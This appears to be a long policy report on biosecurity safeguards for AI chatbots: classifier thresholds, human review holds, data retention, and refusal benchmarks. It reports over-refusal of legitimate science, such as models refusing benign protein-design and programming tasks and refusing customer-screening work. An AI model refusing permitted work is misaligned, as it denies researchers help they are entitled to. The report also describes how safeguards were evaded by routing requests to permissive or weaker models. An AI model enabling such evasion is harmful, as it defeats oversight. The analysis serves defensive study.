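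A lower threshold would also mean reporting many more innocent people to the police. In the example above, about 9,200 harmless cases would reach human reviewers in three months. If the company had to report every case that reached a reviewer, most of the people reported would be scientists, students and people testing the chatbot. For reports to be useful, reviewers would first have to rule out nearly all of these people, but they often cannot tell from the conversation alone whether someone is testing the chatbot or planning to cause harm.

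A case unrelated to biology shows the risk of setting the threshold for police referral too high. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI banned an 18-year-old's account in June 2025, after its systems detected possible violent activity, but didn't refer her to the police. The Canadian police later alleged that she killed eight people in February 2026. It isn't clear that a referral would have prevented the shooting, but the ban only ended her use of that account.

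OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, so the figure does not show whether any referrals concerned biology, or whether OpenAI has lowered its threshold for referral since the cases in the Journal's investigation.

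### The scientists Anthropic blocked

The five cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) give the most detailed public account of what reviewers do with a biology flag. In one, the investigation began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain, spread more easily and evade the immune system better. Such work is dual-use because it can also contribute to a vaccine.

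The classifier had already blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic investigated further because the application indicated that the work would take place at a military research institute. The company found that the request came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and with governments.

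The platform's operator returned within days. It later changed the service to send more permissive models the biology requests that Claude would probably refuse. Anthropic also found signs that the chikungunya research had continued. Anthropic learned a great deal from the review about who was using its models and why, but the bans did little to stop them.

In a second case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so all the conversations took place on its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimated that Claude had mostly given clerical help with planning and data analysis. A company that reviewed only the traffic to its best model would have missed these conversations.

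In the third case, someone used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, and the classifiers did not block it. The application was on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Its stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing one of its genes, but knowing what the gene does could also help someone preserve or strengthen it. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. The classifier let most of that work through by design, because its purpose is to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic banned the accounts in these two cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude.

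A review queue of only blocked requests would therefore have missed at least some of these researchers. Companies also need to look for suspicious accounts, though most of those will belong to people doing ordinary science. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them civilian.

It remains uncertain whether any of the five cases involved a weapons programme. Anthropic says it does not claim that the scientists intended harm, which is partly why it withheld their names, institutions and countries. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quoted Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, on the chikungunya case: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". The company said it had erred on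 the side of caution because missing a real threat could have severe consequences.

Two outside experts who reviewed the report before publication were more certain. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens. Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's. Volz does not say whether either expert saw the conversations behind the report.

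A Reuters article in Business Standard said the findings had "met some skepticism" but did not say from whom or why. Some doubt is justified, because nobody outside Anthropic can check its reading of the research without names or conversations. Anthropic also concludes from the cases that AI companies need to retain data and limit advanced biology help to trusted users, both of which it was already doing.

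The bans are easier to defend than the suspicion about weapons, because the researchers had hidden their location and worked around Anthropic's regional restrictions, which broke the rules whatever their research was for. But those restrictions would not help a reviewer assess a similar grant application from an institute in a country where Claude is available. The reviewer would have to judge the science and the institution, and could easily ban an honest virologist or clear a dishonest one.

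### Privacy and the records that reviewers need

Reviewers can find a pattern only if the company has kept the earlier conversations, but many business customers don't want their conversations kept. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the company checks each request and answer and then discards them. A classifier can still block a dangerous answer as the model writes it, but reviewers can't read the exchange afterwards. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service with zero data retention, which Anthropic says hid the content of the platform's requests.

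Anthropic ended zero data retention by default when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It keeps requests to these models and their answers for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them longer. The same rule covers later Fable and Mythos models, including the two that Anthropic released in November. The rule mainly affected organisations that had arranged for zero data retention. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

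Thirty days is a short time to keep biology requests. If someone at one of these organisations sends a suspicious request every six weeks, Anthropic will have deleted each one before the next arrives, unless one of them leads to an investigation. A longer period would help reviewers connect the requests, but it would also leave more confidential research on Anthropic's computers, where an employee might read it or an intruder might steal it. This risk especially worries drug companies, because their unpublished work is valuable and can resemble the research reviewers are looking for.

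Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, announced a compromise worked out with more than 100 customers. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can keep the stored conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of the traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological capabilities, and send any flags to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. No one at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

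Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn of 2026. In the meantime, it lets some eligible organisations use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal work, although the classifiers still check every request. For Mythos 5.2, the default retention period is still 30 days. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* limits a temporary exception to eligible customers in the company's cybersecurity programme who already have zero data retention, so a biology laboratory with access to the model would not qualify through its life-sciences work.

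OpenAI is trying to avoid retention altogether. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that the company was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers. The system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, without ending the customer's zero data retention. This protects confidential research better than storing a copy would. But a reviewer who sees the signal without the conversation may learn only that something looked wrong, and would need the details to distinguish a vaccine project from a weapons project.

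Enterprise Frontier Safeguards gives the reviewer those details, but the customer now has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. This could work well for a drug company, because its scientists know whether a colleague really is developing a vaccine, and they can ask. A bank may have nobody who can judge a question about virology. If the customer is the problem, like the platform in the chikungunya case, the alert goes to the people Anthropic would want to investigate.

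## Holding an answer until a reviewer decides

The model would write an answer, the company's software would hold it back, and a reviewer would decide whether to release it. A researcher whose blocked request turns out to be harmless could then get the answer after a delay instead of being refused. Classifiers, automated delays and staff who investigate accounts already exist. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described a queue in which a person can release a held biology answer, so the rules for running one are still proposals. Much of the design can come from DNA synthesis companies, some of which have reviewed risky orders for more than a decade.

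### How DNA suppliers hold an order

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence, the order of its chemical letters, to a supplier that makes and ships the molecule. The supplier's software compares the sequence with a database of known ones. According to IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, the software flags the order for an expert if the closest match comes from a harmful pathogen. The supplier holds the order while staff check who the customer is and what the DNA is for, then fills or refuses it.

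*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) describes the forms that IBBIS, a non-profit in Geneva, wrote for these checks. Every new customer gives a name, an institution, contact details and a shipping address. Customers who order a sequence of concern, which is one that could help someone build a dangerous pathogen or toxin, also describe the intended use, prove their identity more strictly (in a video call, for example) and supply evidence such as publications, grants or licences.

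A biosafety officer, who oversees an institution's work with dangerous organisms, can sign the form to approve the project, so the supplier doesn't have to assess the planned use itself. IBBIS at first wanted this signature from every established institution but learned that some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. For customers who cannot get a signature, IBBIS now recommends at least two other signs of legitimacy, such as legal registration or biosafety training.

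Customer checks cost much more than sequence checks. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, cite average costs per gene-length order of £0.95 for checking the customer and £0.10 for checking the sequence. For a flagged order, the customer check costs £73. If suppliers spent nearly all the £0.95 on flagged orders, they would be flagging about 1.3% of orders (0.95 ÷ 73). The true share could well be lower, because routine checks on new customers also cost money, and the £0.95 and £73 figures come from different publications.

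Acelas and colleagues also timed the work. Two of them, both experienced in customer screening, checked 41 profiles of customers with simulated orders and were expected to finish each within 30 minutes. They averaged about 16 minutes per customer, which cost $14.04 at $54 an hour. When an AI model searched the public records and a person made the final decision, the cost fell to $1.18. The best model flagged problems about as accurately as the experts (90.2% against 89.0%). These costs leave out writing to the customer and checking further documents, which may explain much of the gap between $14 and £73.

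As late as July 2026, Acelas and colleagues wrote that no jurisdiction explicitly required suppliers to screen their customers. Voluntary screening had uneven results. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) reports that its writers had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome shipped to their shared office, and that nobody asked them a question.

The United States tightened its rules for buying synthetic DNA on 5 November 2026. Under the new policy, recipients of federal money for life-science research must buy it from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more letters, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't cover privately funded laboratories. Britain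 is also considering a screening law, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reported an objection from Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that a malicious buyer could split an order for synthetic DNA among several suppliers. A hold on AI answers has the same weakness, because a user can split a project into questions that each look harmless.

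### Where the comparison fails

DNA takes time to make and deliver, so a supplier can probably finish a 16-minute check without delaying the order. Chatbot users expect an answer in seconds and will notice the wait for almost any human review.

DNA customers also pay for each order, typically $70 to $210 for a gene-length piece by IFP's estimate, and must give a delivery address. A chatbot user pays little or nothing for an answer and may have given only an email address. The AI company would therefore have less information about the user and less revenue to pay for a check, but it could still afford to review a small number of cases. If a company received a million biology requests a day and sent 109 to reviewers, as in the earlier example, reviews at $14.04 each would cost about $1,500 a day, or 0.15 cents per request. At the £73 that DNA suppliers spend on a flagged order, the total would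 be about £8,000 a day.

The most important difference is that a DNA order specifies exactly what the supplier will make. Software can compare it with a list of dangerous sequences, although Carter and colleagues note that screening tools sort those sequences into different risk levels and no common standard exists. There is no such list for answers, so a reviewer has to read the text and judge what it would allow someone to do. A stored answer gives the reviewer a fixed text to judge, but the user's next question will produce a new one, so approving an answer can't work quite like permitting a supplier to ship one piece of DNA.

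A benchtop synthesiser, a machine that prints DNA in the customer's own laboratory, is a closer match for a chatbot because it also produces things on demand. The new US policy requires the machine to refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, but allows limited offline use under set conditions. This screening is automatic, and a hold would add a human reviewer for the cases that software can't settle.

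### What a hold could look like

A hold makes sense only for requests of intermediate risk. The system should answer plainly harmless questions at once. It should refuse plain requests for help with a weapon, and no reviewer should be able to release an answer to them. A hold would begin when the classifier's score falls between two thresholds and the answer would give meaningful practical help that a legitimate researcher might need. For this to work, the software can't show the answer as the model writes it.

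Suppose the vaccine researcher asks the antibody question and gets a general answer. The researcher then asks which changes in a particular virus would stop antibodies from recognising it, because a good vaccine has to keep working as the virus changes. The system gives a general explanation straight away and holds the detailed answer.

The researcher receives a notice that the system has held an answer about changes to a virus. It states when to expect a decision, what evidence would help, and that a person may read the conversation. The researcher can withdraw the request before that happens. The notice names the subject but not the words that triggered the hold.

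The researcher confirms a university email address and adds a link to a staff page, two publications, a short description of the project and the name of the biosafety officer. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* describes similar US guidance, which recommends that DNA customers declare sequences of concern and send proof of their legitimacy with the order. A chatbot could let researchers attach this evidence before they ask, so a reviewer has it from the start.

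The company could then use a timetable like this one, in which the limits are only illustrative:

| Stage | Who decides | Time limit | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the conversation and account | Software | 2 minutes | The case goes to a trained reviewer |
| Check of identity, institution and purpose | Trained reviewer | 4 working hours | The case goes to a specialist |
| Judgement of what the answer would let someone do | Biologist who knows the field | 2 working days | The system refuses the detailed answer |
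| Appeal | A different biologist | 5 working days | The refusal stands, and the company records a missed deadline |

The clock would stop while the company waited for documents from the user. After two weeks without a reply, the request would lapse.

In the researcher's case, the software finds nothing suspicious in earlier conversations but can't clear a request for this much detail. The trained reviewer confirms that the researcher works at the university and that the publications fit the project. The reviewer also contacts the biosafety officer, using details from the university's website because a malicious user could put a false contact on the form. Up to this point, nobody has needed to read the held answer.

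The specialist then reads it and chooses an outcome:

- Release the whole answer, if it adds little to what a researcher could easily find elsewhere.
- Release a less detailed version that explains the principle and leaves out the specific changes.
- Release the answer under conditions, such as use only for the named project, with closer logging of the account.
- Refuse, with a general reason and an explanation of how to appeal.
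- Refer the case for investigation, if the evidence looks forged or the conversation suggests an intention to cause harm.

The vaccine researcher would probably get either the less detailed version, which might be enough to choose a direction for the project, or a release under conditions, which would suit someone whose biosafety officer had approved the work. Referral should require more than a weak application. Under US guidance from 2024, DNA suppliers were to set criteria in advance for refusing orders, and to report such orders to the authorities, including the FBI where appropriate (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Manufacturers*, 2024). An AI company would need similar criteria, because clumsy project descriptions are much more common than plans to hurt people.

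### If nobody decides in time

Refusal is the better default for the detailed answer, because a company can release a refused answer a week later but can't take back one the user has read. Release by default would also let an attacker get answers by flooding the queue with borderline requests until the deadlines passed.

The earlier example also supports holding answers until they are reviewed. Of the 109 cases that reached reviewers each day, about 100 were harmless and 8.6 were harmful. Releasing them all unread would be better than withholding them all only if the average dangerous release did less than about 12 times as much damage as a wrong refusal. Most dangerous answers would never lead to an attack, but an attack could do so much damage that the average is probably well above this level.

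The best argument against refusing by default when a hold expires is that a company could hire too few reviewers, let most holds expire and still advertise a review process. Scientists in unusual fields would suffer most, because the company would have few specialists who could judge their requests. They would be better off being refused on the first day than waiting a week for the same result.

The company can reduce this problem by giving the general answer immediately, so that the researcher loses only the detail if the hold expires. It should also publish the share of holds that expire and count each one as a failure by the company rather than as a decision about the user. If 30% of holds expired, customers and regulators could see that the company needed more reviewers. A limit on the number of open holds per account would make it harder for one person to fill the queue, though an attacker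 with many accounts could still delay everyone else.

### Can reviewers be fast and expert enough?

Even a delay of two working days may make the tool useless for some work. Scientists often ask a chatbot a series of questions, each depending on the last answer. If ten answers in a row went to a specialist and each took the full two days, an afternoon's conversation would last four weeks. Shorter limits would help, but no human reviewer can work at the pace of a conversation.

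A hold is still better than a refusal for someone who needs a detailed answer once or twice a month. The wait is short compared with ordering materials and running an experiment, and the model can continue with the parts of a task that don't depend on the held answer. Researchers who ask such questions every day need approval in advance.

Finding reviewers who understand the science may be harder. In an IBBIS workshop that Carter and colleagues describe, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to assess orders involving several organisms and came away with a "new appreciation for the other side", the people who do the screening. An expert on one pathogen may know little about the risks or legitimate uses of another. Experts are also expensive. *What Makes Biosecurity Sequence Screening Difficult?*, by Battelle, a company that develops screening software, counts reviewers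 with doctorates among the largest costs and notes that a supplier with irregular orders may not be able to justify employing them full time.

AI companies could share a panel of specialists and send each case to someone who knows the field. They could also leave part of the scientific judgement to the researcher's own institution, as DNA suppliers do when they rely on a biosafety officer's approval of a project. However, Carter and colleagues report that suppliers often struggle to reach these officers, and that approvals don't list every person or sequence involved. An approval is good evidence that the project is real, but the specialist still has to decide whether the answer falls within it.

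AI can take over much of the search for evidence, but the company may need a model with different refusal training. Acelas and colleagues excluded several models from their test, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because the models often refused to screen customers, citing biosecurity concerns.

### Secrecy, consistency and false claims

A review queue would gather dangerous answers and unpublished research in one place. A dishonest reviewer or an intruder could copy either, so the trained reviewer in the timetable checks the person without opening the answer. After declaring any competing research, the specialist could read the answer in a system that blocks copying and records every access. Drug companies may still object to an outsider reading their work. Their own scientists could review the held answers, much as customers handle their own alerts under Anthropic's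 Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but then the AI company would have to trust them.

The company could avoid storing dangerous text by reviewing the request before the model writes anything. This protects confidentiality better, but the reviewer would have to guess what the answer would contain. Reviewing the request first makes sense when almost any detailed answer would be too dangerous to release. For other requests, reading the answer should lead to fewer unnecessary refusals.

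Two reviewers may also reach different decisions about the same answer, and automated reviewers are inconsistent too. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the titles and abstracts of 1,000 biology papers three times on 17 criteria related to dual-use risk. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, agreement between runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across the criteria. Only eight criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions.

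The two criteria with the lowest agreement were ones that Sharma and colleagues had defined for their own study, which suggests that clear and tested criteria matter. A company could write its criteria with worked examples, give a sample of cases to two specialists who don't see each other's decisions, and revise any criterion they often disagree on. If they disagree about a live case, a third specialist could decide. This costs more, so it makes sense mainly for the most dangerous answers.

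Consistent reviews can also be unfair if every reviewer makes the same mistake. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that honest scientists at reputable universities in some sub-Saharan countries commonly write from personal email accounts. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) reports that email checks missed more warning signs for Chinese customers, largely for the same reason. A rule that treated personal email accounts as suspicious would turn away honest scientists in both places. Users should be able to prove their identity in other ways.

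Applicants can lie. DNA suppliers told Carter and colleagues that customers often state only "research purposes", and a malicious user could write something much more convincing. A reviewer should give little weight to the description alone and more to evidence that the user doesn't control, such as a publication record or a biosafety officer whom the reviewer contacts independently. These checks will stop many impostors, but they won't stop a real scientist who hides the purpose of their research. In its investigations, Anthropic found scientists whose intentions remained unclear even after months of evidence.

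Checks can still discourage people they would fail to catch. IFP argues that a buyer who can't tell which DNA suppliers screen their orders must either risk an investigation or give up. A malicious chatbot user who gave a reviewer a false identity would face a similar risk, although someone who could get the same help from an open-weight model would have no reason to take that risk.

### Appeals and outside checks

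A refused researcher should be able to appeal to a specialist who had no part in the first decision. The refusal has to include a reason specific enough to make an appeal useful. A researcher who reads "We could not confirm your institution" knows what to send, and one who reads "the answer contains too much practical detail" can ask for less. If the company suspects misuse, it may have to give the researcher a vaguer reason, but it should show the second specialist the full one. If the appeal succeeds, the company should also correct the researcher's record so that the old refusal doesn't count against the next request.

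Appeals reveal only wrong refusals, because researchers will complain about those but nobody who receives a dangerous answer will report it. A company that judged its reviewers by successful appeals would therefore push them towards releasing too much. To catch wrongly released answers, it also needs to recheck a random sample of them and send its reviewers invented harmful requests with plausible evidence.

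Someone outside the company should run some of these tests. According to IFP, US rules from 2024 let DNA suppliers certify their own screening, and independent tests later showed that some suppliers who claimed to screen didn't do it well enough. Under the 2026 policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, will do the testing by trying to get dangerous orders past suppliers and their screening software. According to 王, Drew Endy of Stanford University told Science that the agency has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

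Tests of AI reviewers would have to be fairly large. If outside testers sent 50 invented harmful requests and the reviewers released no answers, the true rate of wrong releases could still be as high as about 6% (the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 ÷ 50). With 300 requests, the limit would fall to about 1%. The testers would also need to vary the cover stories, because 300 versions of one story would mostly measure whether reviewers recognised that story.

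Auditors also need records of real decisions. DNA suppliers will have to keep theirs for eight years, whereas Anthropic normally deletes conversations with its Fable models after 30 days. An AI company could keep the reviewer's decision, reasons and evidence for longer than the answer. This would protect more of the user's research, but an auditor who couldn't read the answer could check only whether the reviewer had followed the procedure, not whether the answer was safe to release.

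## What tests show about wrong refusals and missed risks

Outsiders can test an AI system without seeing the company's records by sending it requests that experts have sorted into those it should answer and those it should stop. Researchers published four such tests between May and July 2026. A fifth study, from February 2026, looked at whether safeguards hindered people with little training in biology. None of the five studies reports results for Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so they describe the safeguards on earlier models.

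### Sensitivity, specificity and selectivity

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of harmful requests that a system stops. Specificity is the share of harmless requests that it answers. Selectivity, which statisticians call Youden's J, is the share of harmful requests it stops minus the share of harmless requests it stops. A system that stops the same share of both has a selectivity of zero, however large that share is.

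In this invented example, three systems each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

| System | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Sensitivity | Specificity | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket | 95 | 90 | 95% | 10% | 5 points |
| Cautious | 100 | 45 | 100% | 55% | 55 points |
| Selective | 80 | 5 | 80% | 95% | 75 points |

The blanket system refuses most often, 185 times out of 200, but it barely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The selective system has the highest selectivity, but it lets through 20 harmful requests, while the cautious system lets through none. Selectivity gives a percentage point of missed harmful requests the same weight as a percentage point of wrongly refused harmless ones. A company that considers a dangerous answer much worse than a wrong refusal could reasonably prefer the cautious system.

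A count of stopped requests, such as Anthropic's 85% fall in biology fallbacks, gives neither sensitivity nor specificity.

### Fifty-two models and three sets of prompts

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. The prompts form three sets:

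- **Catastrophe avoidance (249 prompts):** the narrow range of topics most relevant to a catastrophic attack. A model should refuse these for everyone, apart from specially vetted researchers who test safeguards.
- **Biomedical dual-use research (149 prompts):** methods with legitimate uses and notable potential for misuse. A model should refuse these for the public and answer them for verified researchers.
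- **Related biology (144 prompts):** harmless questions, including some that come close to a dangerous subject. A model should always answer these.

The antibody question would probably belong in the third set, and a detailed request to help a virus escape antibodies in one of the other two.

Marshall and colleagues sent each prompt to each model ten times, as a single message with no earlier conversation. Three smaller AI models then judged whether each response contained what the user had asked for. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer, but a vague reply or one about a related subject counted as a refusal.

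Refusal rates on the two sets of prompts that models should not answer for the public ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, and the exceptions were mainly Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and the other Claude models answered between 86% and 89%.

The strictest models made the most wrong refusals, but a developer can stop more dangerous answers without losing as many harmless ones. Marshall and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro twice and found that its refusal rate on the dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% in May to 73.5% in July, while its answers to the harmless prompts hardly changed. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, cites this in its summary, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, as evidence that a model can become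 safer without refusing more ordinary science.

SecureBio also notes that most of the wrong refusals were of questions that bordered on dangerous subjects, and attributes them to misjudged borderline cases. This is more worrying for vaccine researchers and biosafety officers, whose ordinary questions are often close to that border, than for someone who asks how cells divide.

Nearly every model had the same weak spot, a theme in the catastrophe set that Marshall and colleagues left unnamed for safety. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it, and it accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered. A model with an average refusal rate of 95% can therefore still refuse very little on one subject.

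The scores also went out of date quickly. While Gemini became stricter, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3% on the dangerous prompts, and xAI's Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95%. A customer who chose Grok for its May score would have been using a noticeably more permissive system with the same name by July.

A high score for one model is weak evidence of what a determined person can find out, because that person can also ask other models. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse when the public asks, and a user who asked six models could get answers to 388. No open-weight model refused half of the 398. Marshall and colleagues recorded only whether a response contained the requested information, without checking whether it was correct or usable. They describe the score as an upper limit on access to information,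 so it doesn't measure how much the answers would help an attacker or how much refusals reduce the risk of an attack.

The tests didn't cover jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English, all of which could lower the refusal rates. The combined score also counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, on the assumption that the user is a member of the public, although the same refusal would be an error if the user were a verified researcher.

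### Why the refusal rate ranks models badly

The harmless prompts in BioTIER were generally shorter and more conceptual than the dangerous ones, so a model could partly tell them apart by style. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem with matched sets of three requests. The requests in each set describe the same protein-design task in similar words but have different targets. In one set, the user wants to design a protein that binds tightly to a human receptor (benign), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline), or a bacterial toxin on the US list of controlled agents (dual-use). If a model refuses only the last request, the target is the likely reason.

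There were 47 sets, or 141 prompts, and Weidener and colleagues sent each one to 19 models five times. A panel of AI judges classified the responses, and no judge rated a model from its own company. The study had several other controls:

- The researchers checked that prompts at the three levels of risk did not differ significantly in length, and that no technical keyword appeared at only one level.
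- Every model received the same short instruction to act as a helpful research assistant in computational biology.
- One group of tasks involved only programming, where a well-designed system should refuse almost nothing. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of them.
- Fifteen extra prompts stated a harmful aim, asked for a procedure and gave no defensive or medical purpose. Any well-designed system should refuse at least 95% of these.

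The table gives the results for six of the models:

| Model | All 141 prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Selectivity (points) | Openly harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 67.1 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 | 100% |
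| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 | 96% |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, looks like the safest of the 19 models by refusal rate, but its selectivity is close to zero because it refused benign requests almost as often as dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate and first by selectivity.

The same problem appears within one family of models. The overall refusal rate rose from 75% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 91% with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.5 had already refused every dual-use request, so almost all the new refusals were of benign requests. A scientist working on human proteins lost answers, and the test showed no gain in safety.

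This ranking depends on whether a model should refuse the dual-use prompts. These prompts keep a research purpose, and a protein that binds to a toxin could become an antidote. If experts decided that a model should answer them, Grok's 81.7% would be a rate of wrong refusals. When selectivity is measured with the openly harmful prompts instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 92 points rather than 13, close to Grok's 97. Weidener and colleagues report both versions and prefer the one based on dual-use prompts because it tests a finer distinction. But a model that refuses all work on a toxin hasn't necessarily distinguished an attacker from someone developing an antidote.

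The refusal rate also doesn't capture partly helpful answers. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but often gave hedged or incomplete answers, with Gemini 3.1 Pro giving such answers 64% of the time. These answers could be full procedures with a disclaimer or a few harmless generalities, and Weidener and colleagues have not yet examined which. They also define refusal differently in different parts of the study. GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42% of the dual-use prompts under one definition and 31% under another, so small differences between models mean little.

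Results from one test may not hold in another. Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything in RefusalBench, but in BioTIER it refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts and answered almost all the harmless ones. Neither study explains the gap, but the two teams used different prompts and instructions, and may have reached the model through services with different filters. Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 21% of the harmless prompts in BioTIER and 77% of those in RefusalBench, probably in part because RefusalBench covers only protein design. A laboratory choosing a model would learn more from a small test on its own questions than from either ranking.

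### Do the safeguards react to the biology or to the words?

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that can open files and run programs over many steps. Fourteen specialists wrote 107 tasks. Of these, 61 are routine analyses adapted from published research that often contain alarming words. The other 46 look like ordinary research requests but contain a hidden hazard, usually in the attached data.

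One routine task, which resembles work on antivenoms, is to design small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin. One risky task is to help produce an unnamed protein whose sequence is in an attached file. The agent has to open the file and analyse the sequence to discover that the protein is a toxin.

Wintermute and colleagues ran every task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the risky ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than risky ones, so their selectivity was negative.

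Across the 16 combinations, the systems that refused more of the risky tasks also refused more of the routine ones. The correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. If stricter systems were better at examining the biology, they would find more of the concealed toxins and could still allow the antivenom work. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the wording of the request causes both kinds of refusal. Some of the risky tasks contained technical phrases such as "protein expression", which a filter might react to without detecting the hazard.

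The correlation is weak evidence by itself, because a company that is more cautious in general would refuse more requests of both kinds even if its system understood the biology. The 16 combinations also include only ten models from four companies, so many probably share a filter. Better evidence is that most refusals came from the companies' filters, which blocked the request before the agent could reason about the data.

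None of these studies reports directly testing whether the systems react to alarming words or to the biology itself. Such a test would change the alarming words in a task while keeping the biology the same, then change the biology while keeping the words. RefusalBench comes closest, and its results suggest that the systems react to more than the names of pathogens. When the target was a harmless human protein, Claude models refused 84% of requests to design an enzyme but only 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure. However, the wording also reveals the type of task, and Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out a keyword filter.

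More reasoning may help, but the evidence so far is thin. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of performing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the risky tasks, up from 13%. In one combination, GPT-5.5 also refused 20% of the routine tasks by its own judgement, compared with 4% when it was simply asked to do the work, so some of the improvement may be extra caution. The filters had blocked so many requests that few cases remained to compare.

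Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that an ideal system would answer every routine task, since some tasks are dual-use and each company has to decide how strict to be. But if they are right about the wording, reviewers who see only the requests a filter flags would spend their time on antivenom research and would not see the toxin in the attached file.

### Which part of the system stopped the answer?

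When a user doesn't get an answer, the model may have declined, the company's filter may have blocked the request, or a later check, possibly run by another company whose app uses the model, may have removed the answer. Testers have to record which of these happened, because each needs a different fix. In BioSecBench-Refusal, filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5 and the model declined 4%, so training the model to refuse less would have restored few of the lost answers. Similarly, Marshall and colleagues could trace the change in Gemini 3.1 Pro to a filter, because the share of refusals that came from Google's system had risen from none to almost all.

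A check can also get credit for work that another part did. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, separated what a model's provider stopped from what a later check stopped. The selectivity of the whole system is the sum of two parts:

selectivity of the whole = selectivity of the provider + change due to the later check

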